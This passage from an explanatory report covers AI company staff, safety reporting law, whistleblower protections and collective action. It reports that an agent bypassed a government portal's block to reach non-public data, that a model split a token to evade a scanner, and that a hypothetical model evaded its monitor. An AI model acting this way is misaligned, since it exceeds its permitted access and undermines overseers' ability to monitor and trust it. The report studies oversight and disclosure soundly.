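Safety staff can also argue that their work helps the product. Goldman notes that researchers worried about future AI produced some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. Customers and executives want these safeguards too, and a safety team that can point to such results will have an easier time asking for compute.

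The objection is that a team which keeps choosing work for these reasons may end up doing the wrong work. Suppose executives score a project by adding its value to the product to its value for safety, after multiplying the latter by a weight $w$. Making a coding agent more reliable is worth 8 for the product and 2 for safety. Finding out whether a model could hide a goal throughout its training is worth 1 and 9. Executives prefer the second project only if

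$$1 + 9w > 8 + 2w, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad w > 1$$

If they give safety half as much weight as the product, the reliability project scores 9 and the team's study scores 5.5. The team could redesign the study to be more useful to the product, but to outscore the reliability project, it would have to raise the study's product value from 1 to more than 4.5 without reducing its safety value. The team might end up studying a different question as a result.

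OpenAI moved in this direction after Leike left. Altman and Brockman said they wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and Kahn described their approach as emphasizing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. Their case was reasonable, since researchers can check their ideas against a real model instead of guessing how a future one will behave. It also isn't a bad sign in itself if the research is useful to the product. But some dangers may appear only in much more capable models, and a company that waits for such a model before funding the research may not have time to finish it.

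The team lead usually has some choice about which projects to run within a quota. They can use popular work to justify the quota and reserve part of it, perhaps a fifth, for questions that no product team is asking. If urgent requests from product teams keep reducing the reserved part, the lead can show executives how much has been lost and ask them to replace it.

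## Telling governments about capabilities and incidents

Governments can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, so they depend on somebody telling them. The company can report an incident or a risk itself, an outside evaluator can publish what it found, or an employee can go to the authorities. The law requires companies to report some incidents and risks. Before a company can report an incident, engineers and evaluators usually have to notice it and judge how serious it was.

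### What companies have to report

California's reporting law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment brought the act close to the Californian law. Both laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and put further duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

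The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. Companies can either sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and a summary of the RAISE Act from IRMI, which publishes on risk and insurance.

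| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Rules from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
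| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Internal use | Incidents, plus a confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Incidents at any stage of a model's life |

The Californian report can be very short, giving the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The European reports eventually need much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the cause and any pattern of near misses. A signatory must update its first report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Engineers make the European reports possible by keeping good logs, because nobody can reconstruct a chain of events from overwritten records.

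The rules on internal use are weaker than they look. Kwon and Casper point out that both state laws call for a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators get summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. In Europe, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report when it places a model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's procedures, unless something goes wrong.

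Whoever drafts the summary of internal risks therefore controls much of what a state knows about an unreleased model. An earlier version of the California bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal models, but that requirement was removed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, so journalists and rivals cannot spot omissions. California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule for its summaries, while New York's office has to agree to any alternative.

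thezvi doubts that required reports can constrain a company that wants to game them. He says that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and reads this as one document for the law and another "for real". A narrower legal document may also be ordinary caution, since a large developer in California can be fined for failing to comply with its own published framework. Either way, staff who want a commitment to have legal force should check which document contains it.

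### The judgements staff make first

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
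- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the last definition can apply without injury or damage, so it is the most likely to matter for incidents like those of 2026, but it is also the hardest to apply. The OpenAI model that split an authentication token in two to get it past a scanner clearly got round its developer's controls. But it wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so, and a lawyer could argue that it hadn't deceived anyone. Somebody would also have to decide whether the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported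 this one.

The engineer who reads the log judges the event before any lawyer does, and if they file it as a minor bug, it may never reach the people who know the legal definition of an incident. A safety team could add two questions to its bug form: whether the model hid something from the company, and whether the test was meant to make it do so. This would take an afternoon and wouldn't need an executive's approval.

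Staff also affect when the deadline begins. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's runs from the day the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. The European Code's runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

Suppose an incident must be reported under the European, New York and Californian rules. On March 1, 2027, an engineer sees that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. On March 4 the team has enough facts to reasonably believe that this was a critical safety incident, and on March 20 the company formally concludes that it was. The European report is due on March 6 if the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, and the New York report is due on March 7. The Californian report is due on March 19 if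 the company discovered the incident when its team had the facts, or on April 4 if it discovered the incident only when it reached its formal conclusion.

A dated message from the engineer on March 4, stating the facts and what they seem to mean, would make the later Californian date much harder to defend. It would also give the company's lawyers two weeks they might otherwise have lost. Colleagues sometimes discourage such messages because a court may one day read them, but that is a reason to write them carefully rather than avoid writing them.

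A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can also break the Californian law, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour, so California's maximum fine for one violation is about what OpenAI spends on that review in two days.

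The larger drawbacks of reporting are embarrassment, investigations and lawsuits. Confidentiality reduces the embarrassment, though both states may pass reports to other parts of government. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. An employee arguing for a report could cite this, but it doesn't rule out action by the Commission.

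### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models, and when the website blocked its access to some information, it bypassed the block. It reached internal file names and statistics that weren't public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

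The timeline comes mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23. Dates are in Australian time except for the first, when it was already June 19 in Australia.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of billions of old test and training runs |
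| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers hear of the breach |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
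| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public after a call with Altman |
| October 6 | An OpenAI executive admits at a parliamentary hearing that the company should have given notice much sooner |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to July 18, but the documents and other reports date it to June, so July is probably a mistake.

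About eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done. It found the breach in old runs during a wider review prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. So either no monitor raised an alert in June, or nobody recognised the alert's importance. OpenAI can't be blamed for not reporting a breach it didn't know about, but it had let an agent with reduced safeguards use the live internet without monitoring it closely enough.

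OpenAI then waited just over four weeks before emailing the Australians. It told them it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said at the October hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before speaking to the organisations affected. He said it had since learned that it is better to give notice with partial information.

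This attributes the delay to a decision to keep investigating, but doesn't identify which office was responsible. Security staff may have needed the time to work out what the agent had touched. Lawyers or executives may have held back a notice that was ready to send. The notice may also have waited behind others, since OpenAI has now warned more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind. The published record doesn't name anyone who asked to send it earlier or anyone who refused.

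The extra weeks of investigation helped the Australians less than they might have expected. OpenAI's email described the weakness and offered a briefing, but Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government wasn't confident it understood what the agent had done until the briefing. Officials could have had that briefing in August and asked their own questions while OpenAI was still investigating.

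OpenAI added to the delay by writing to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. This is a normal way for one security team to warn another, and whoever sent the email may have thought they were following good practice. But the email also disclosed that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system, which ministers would want to know. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A phone call to the signals intelligence agency might have saved most of that time.

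Governments can have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet for a while. On September 18 the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI had just announced that it would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide whether a victim's request can extend the deadline, and for how long.

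California law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around the website's controls but, as far as outsiders know, not OpenAI's. The European five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but lawyers could dispute whether this one was serious and whether European rules cover a breach in Australia. The deadlines are still a useful comparison. Counting from August 12, New York's 72 hours would have ended on August 15 and California's 15 days on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

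These deadlines also apply to reports to regulators and don't give the owner of a hacked system a right to be told. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome such a rule. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

Staff at any company that runs agents can prepare to notify governments of a breach without waiting for a law. They can keep a list of people to call in each government and draft a notice with separate sections for what the company knows, what it suspects and what it hasn't checked. They can also ask executives to agree in advance that the security team will send this notice within a few days of recording a breach. An executive could still stop the notice, but would have to intervene deliberately.

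### Evaluators with access to the company

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. OpenAI made a matching commitment.

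Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is helpful but overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, agreed on the terms of access with them and could presumably let the arrangements lapse. An evaluator who publishes something damaging has to consider whether the company will be less open next time.

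METR's autumn review of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and staff interviews, is the best example so far of what a government can learn this way. It revealed roughly when the company had finished training three unreleased models, which no system card would have done. However, Anthropic redacted parts of the public version, so officials who read it can learn what METR thinks but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

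SB 53 offers a model for limiting this problem. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An employee who helps negotiate an evaluator's access could propose the same terms for the evaluator's report. They could also propose that a named government office receive the unredacted version in confidence.

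thezvi, who complains that evaluators haven't received everything an employee would, thinks the main reason is intellectual property, which makes full access expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing else to hide. This is plausible, since Anthropic gave a competitive reason for its redactions.

The companies' concern is also reasonable, because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and full access would make its staff familiar with the most valuable secrets of two direct competitors. A company could share its safety tests and withhold its training methods, but Amodei wants evaluators to assess those methods too, and a flaw in them may make a model dangerous. Giving a few named people access on the company's own computers would be a better way to protect secrets than refusing access altogether. Staff would need time to prepare the records and answer questions about them.

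Mid-level staff do most of that work. Evaluators can't ask for a dataset they don't know exists, so an engineer who tells them where the useful records are can make a large difference to what they find. This is usually safe for the engineer if the access agreement covers those records, but much riskier if it doesn't, because the law gives little clear protection to someone who takes a concern to a private evaluator.

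### What protects an employee who reports alone

SB 53's new protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That almost certainly includes employees who evaluate dangerous capabilities or run the monitoring of a company's agents, but probably not an engineer who works on the speed of a chatbot. The Legislature removed contractors from the protections before it passed the bill, even though outside firms do some of the industry's testing.

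To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting. The employee doesn't have to be right, but a worry that the company is generally moving too fast would probably be too vague. Evidence of a smaller harm, such as a model that gives customers bad financial advice, would usually fall outside the law.

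The employee may disclose this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list. The company may not retaliate for a disclosure to anyone on the list or use a contract to prevent one.

The Office of Emergency Services isn't either, even though its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lets the public report critical safety incidents through its website. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 leaves in place, protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law to the government. It would probably protect an employee who used that website, including one who isn't a covered employee under SB 53. But it might not protect someone who reported a danger that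 broke no law.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any the report accuses. This could be a mid-level employee's most reliable way to reach the board, because the law requires the company to pass the report on. But the employee may not stay anonymous for long if only a few people knew about the problem.

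An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They first have to show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can make it pay the employee's legal fees. These protections are strong, but a lawsuit can still take years, and a future employer may quietly prefer someone who has never sued.

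Nobody outside government yet knows how often employees have used the new protections. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about the disclosures the office has reviewed.

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster. In Europe, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* describes a protection broader in one respect than California's, since it extends to anyone who did work for the company and gives competent authorities information about a systemic risk. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. But the Code gives this as one example of a healthy attitude to risk, so it is less firm than a statute. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act, and the directive leaves much of the detail to national law.

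US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill protects nobody until Congress passes it, so an employee shouldn't rely on it without asking a lawyer about its current status. The federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced in September 2025 and is mainly about testing. It would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. If a company used a model only internally, officials might find out about it only from an employee.

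### An evaluator who thinks a result is missing

In an invented case, an evaluator at a large developer in California ran 200 test sessions to see whether a new model would try to avoid its monitor. The model tried in 12 sessions, and the monitor missed 6 of the attempts. In the system card, the developer calls monitoring effective and doesn't mention the test.

The evaluator should probably start by asking the person who drafted the card why the result was left out. There may be a good reason, such as a fault in the test or a later version of the monitor that caught all 12 attempts. The answer also matters legally, because a company that omitted the result in good faith and for a sensible reason may not have broken the law. The evaluator should write down the date and the reply.

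If the reply is unconvincing, the evaluator has to consider whether the omission could be a violation. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework, along with their results. An omission from those summaries could break the law, but one exploratory test might not count as part of such an assessment. The developer also may not make a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Whether it did so here depends partly on how people describe the result:

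$$\frac{6}{200} = 3\% \text{ of sessions} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{6}{12} = 50\% \text{ of attempts}$$

A colleague could honestly say that the monitor failed in only 3% of sessions, and the evaluator could reply that it missed half of what it was meant to catch. The second description is more relevant to whether the monitor works, but 12 attempts is a small sample, and a court might accept that a reasonable person could have left the result out.

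The test result almost certainly isn't a critical safety incident, because the test was designed to bring out this behaviour. So the company had no duty to report it within 15 days, and the evaluator's complaint has to be about the card.

The evaluator is very likely a covered employee and could take the complaint to a manager, the anonymous internal channel or the attorney general. The log and the published card would be good evidence of reasonable cause. Reasonable cause would be harder to show if the result were missing from the confidential summary of internal risks, because the evaluator might never see that summary and would have to rely on colleagues' accounts of it.

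Telling an embedded evaluator is less certain to be protected. If the company has already given METR access to the test logs, pointing to the right one may be part of the employee's job. If it hasn't, doing so would give confidential material to a private organisation that SB 53 doesn't list. The law also doesn't specify whether an employee may copy documents to support a protected disclosure, so it is safer to describe where the log is than to copy it.

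Protection may also depend on location. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, but that leaves open whether it protects an employee who works in the company's New York office. An evaluator in California who wrote to the European AI Office may not be protected either, because that office is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority. An hour with an employment lawyer before the disclosure could clear up some of this.

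## How staff act on decisions reserved for executives

Most disagreements inside an AI company don't involve lawbreaking, so an employee who expects executives to make a bad decision often has nothing to report to a regulator. Employees who also have no say in the decision can still try to change it in several ways.

| What staff can do | Intended effect | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
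| Object internally | Executives learn something new, or see that people they respect disagree | Knowledge of the decision before it is final | Executives listen and go ahead anyway |
| Write a joint letter | Others see how common the view is and feel safer agreeing | A demand that many people can support | The demand becomes so mild that it changes nothing |
| Threaten to leave together | Executives fear that the company can't run without the signatories | Enough people who mean it, and somewhere for them to go | Too few sign, or executives think they are bluffing |
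| Resign in protest | Giving up a job shows that the concern is sincere | An audience, and a clear explanation | The company hires a replacement and attention fades |
| Speak publicly and stay | Outsiders learn what insiders think | An employer that tolerates it | The company restricts or dismisses the speaker, or senior colleagues stop listening |

### Objecting inside the company

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin took the account from a letter by members of Congress, who took it from The New York Times, so it may have lost some detail.

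The two employees seem to have been right. In October OpenAI ran its new monitors on records of the incident, and they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The monitors probably did better in this test than they would have at the time, because engineers built them after they knew what had gone wrong. But even a much weaker monitor might have given staff a few hours' warning. Since the executives were worried about time, the employees might have done better to propose a monitor for only the riskiest tests, with an estimate of how long it would delay the launch.

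Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, got further with a different objection. He feared that new designs would let models reason at length while writing down fewer steps, leaving monitors less to read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes how he posted an outside researcher's proposal against such designs in a Slack channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August he and some colleagues had written their own version, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

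After OpenAI had fired Balesni, its research leaders publicly agreed that keeping frontier models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. That was a success for a researcher with no approval power, although it is easier to agree that a commitment is necessary than to make one.

Staff can't object to decisions they don't know about. In late 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law. Under the draft, a training run could be halted only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a federal court, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the secrecy made it very hard for insiders to object. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited state laws, though Wiblin doubts that the new text will let states halt training.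 Policy staff could ask the company to show such drafts to its safety researchers before sending them to legislators.

### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by that morning, and the total soon passed 700. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to fire Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

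OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to choose the chief executive and staff had none, yet it took staff less than two days to reverse the decision to fire Sam Altman. More than 90% of them made the same demand, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. Investors also wanted Altman back. Employees had money at stake too, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed without him.

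Staff used this power to help a chief executive against the directors who were supposed to oversee him. Their letter weakened the people best placed to impose caution, though staff weren't rejecting caution itself, since the board hadn't cited a dispute over safety. TIME reports that a law firm later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he regained his board seat in March 2024.

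Staff who wanted a long pause in training would find it harder to copy the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit unless Sam Altman returned. Bringing Altman back protected the value of employees' shares, whereas a pause could reduce it. The employers most eager to hire staff who left would probably be rival AI companies, so leaving might only move the work elsewhere.

They would also have trouble getting started. Suppose ten colleagues would each sign a threat to leave once enough others had. One needs no other signatures, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up signing. But if the person who needed one other signature decides to wait for two, the list stops at a single name, even though the other nine haven't changed their minds. An organiser can avoid this by collecting signatures in confidence and promising to release them only if at least eight people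 sign. Eight of the ten will accept that condition, because each of them needs at most seven others.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a "right to warn" the public about risks. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, support open criticism, and create a way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent bodies. They also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who went public after those channels had failed.

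OpenAI had already conceded part of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April, though he believed this would cost him millions of dollars in shares. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI dropped them. His refusal probably contributed to this change, but the letter came too late to have done so.

Political attention followed the letter that summer. In July whistleblowers told the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements might penalise staff who took concerns to federal officials. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) describes Senator Chuck Grassley's request for the documents, which OpenAI had not yet provided. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that OpenAI, replying to five other senators, said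 it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its compute for safety research. OpenAI had disbanded the team at the centre of that promise about two months earlier.

California's 2025 law partly meets the signatories' demands. Its anonymous channel reaches the board, but the law doesn't cover disclosures to the press. The letter probably helped bring the problem to legislators' attention, but they had also heard about it from journalists and the whistleblowers' complaint.

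Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, opposed the letter. He argued that safety work depends on trusting colleagues to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". He had a point, because a team that fears leaks may stop writing down its worries or invite fewer people to meetings. But William Saunders, who signed the letter, thought Altman resisted oversight, and confidentiality is much less useful if executives ignore what they hear in confidence.

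Former staff later appealed to officials who could block a decision. In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring, which would have removed the nonprofit's control, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*. Under the final terms, the nonprofit kept control. The group's appeal was not the only pressure on OpenAI, since Elon Musk was also suing over the restructuring and the attorneys general had their own concerns.

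### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down and did not ask any company to stop.

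The letter eventually had 1,386 signatories, according to Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes her guess that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. The number is large for a public letter, but the share of staff who signed was far smaller than in 2023, and nobody threatened to leave.

Executives also signed, including Dario Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the idea. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So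 this was only partly a case of staff pressuring executives.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, suggested that such a letter can also help by establishing "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. A researcher may privately want a slowdown but assume that colleagues would think it naive. Once more than 1,000 of them have signed, everyone knows that the view is common, and knows that everyone else knows it too.

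### Whether the letter caused what followed

The steps that followed match the signatories' request to varying degrees, and each has other plausible causes.

| 2026 | What followed | Match with the request | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Weak: signatories wanted government-backed tools | Models breaking into other organisations' systems |
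| September 12 | Leaders of four companies endorse a slower pace | Strong, including the word "pace" | METR's report on the break-in, a researcher's resignation, political pressure |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Partial: the government is involved, but the Accord covers internal controls and audits | Companies' wish to avoid stricter rules |
| November | OpenAI agrees to admit four outside assessors | Weak: they examine one company's safety | Altman's September pledge and the Accord |

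The September statements are the most plausible effect of the letter, but for Amodei and Altman they mostly continued a position each already held. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them that evening. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Altman had said on the day it was published that companies might have to pace development.

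Musk's case is more informative because he had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. The letter alone evidently hadn't persuaded him, and something that happened in August or September probably did. Berkowitz points to public alarm, unpopular data centres and legislators who, 51 days before the midterm elections, thought a crackdown would win votes. He thinks publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules written entirely by others.

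The letter's clearest effect may have been on vocabulary. Wang, a mid-level researcher, coined "pacing" in this sense, according to a letter that she and two colleagues wrote to OpenAI, and within two months Amodei and Altman were both using it. Executives could accept this word for slowing down because it doesn't commit anyone to stopping, but its vagueness also makes it easy for them to claim that they are already pacing.

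OpenAI's later conduct shows that a company may deliver less than its executive publicly endorsed. thezvi judges that OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors give them less access than Altman promised in September, and notes that OpenAI announced the agreements without mentioning his pledge. Staff who win a promise from an executive would benefit from getting its terms in writing while the public is still paying attention.

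### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked on pre-training there and, before that, at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, so it would be hard to accuse him of trying to raise the company's value.

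Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but warned that it would have to cut corners as the race tightened. This admission makes him more credible, but it left officials with no violation to investigate. He asked other researchers to "call for different conditions", and raised the possibility of agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some capability work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

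Four days later, the leaders of the four companies endorsed a slower pace. Coxon's posts came closer to that endorsement than the July letter did, and they helped create the political pressure that Berkowitz describes. But Coxon had reacted to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". That report relied on OpenAI employees, including Tomek Korbak, the investigation's technical contact, who had argued internally that METR needed more access. If Coxon's resignation influenced the executives, the people who had stayed and helped produce the evidence deserve some of the credit.

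Most resignations attract far less attention. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 without publicly explaining why. Jan Leike explained his own resignation that month, which made the shortage of compute for safety research public but didn't save his team. Coxon had the advantage of speaking within days of an alarming report, when journalists and legislators were already looking for someone to explain it.

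### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang. All three worked on safety and had publicly criticised the direction of AI development. Korbak had written that he was happy to be allowed to say he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does".

OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model after an article in The Information. Its security staff asked to see the three researchers' personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR investigate the break-in. A week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

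| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | The mishandling went beyond their work with one outside group |
| Disappearing messages | A basic security practice | OpenAI hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
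| An executive's email | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't the problem |
| Effect on colleagues | Staff are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders | OpenAI doesn't fire people for raising concerns |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the company referred to a further "significant breach of trust" that the researchers hadn't mentioned, but it didn't explain what this was.

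Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled. The leak investigation gives the company's account some support, while the vagueness of its explanation supports the researchers' account. Both could be partly true if managers enforced a real rule more strictly against people they found troublesome. In any case, other employees may become more cautious because they can't tell which behaviour led to the dismissals.

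On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13, and no reply appears to be public. They wrote as individual members, not on behalf of Congress, and can't compel an answer by themselves.

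Korbak now wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Anthropic has done part of this by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Staff at a company without such rules can ask for written permission that names the outsider, the subject and the channel. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, but the authorisation evidently didn't settle whether they could use Signal.

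### Whether a dozen public statements would matter

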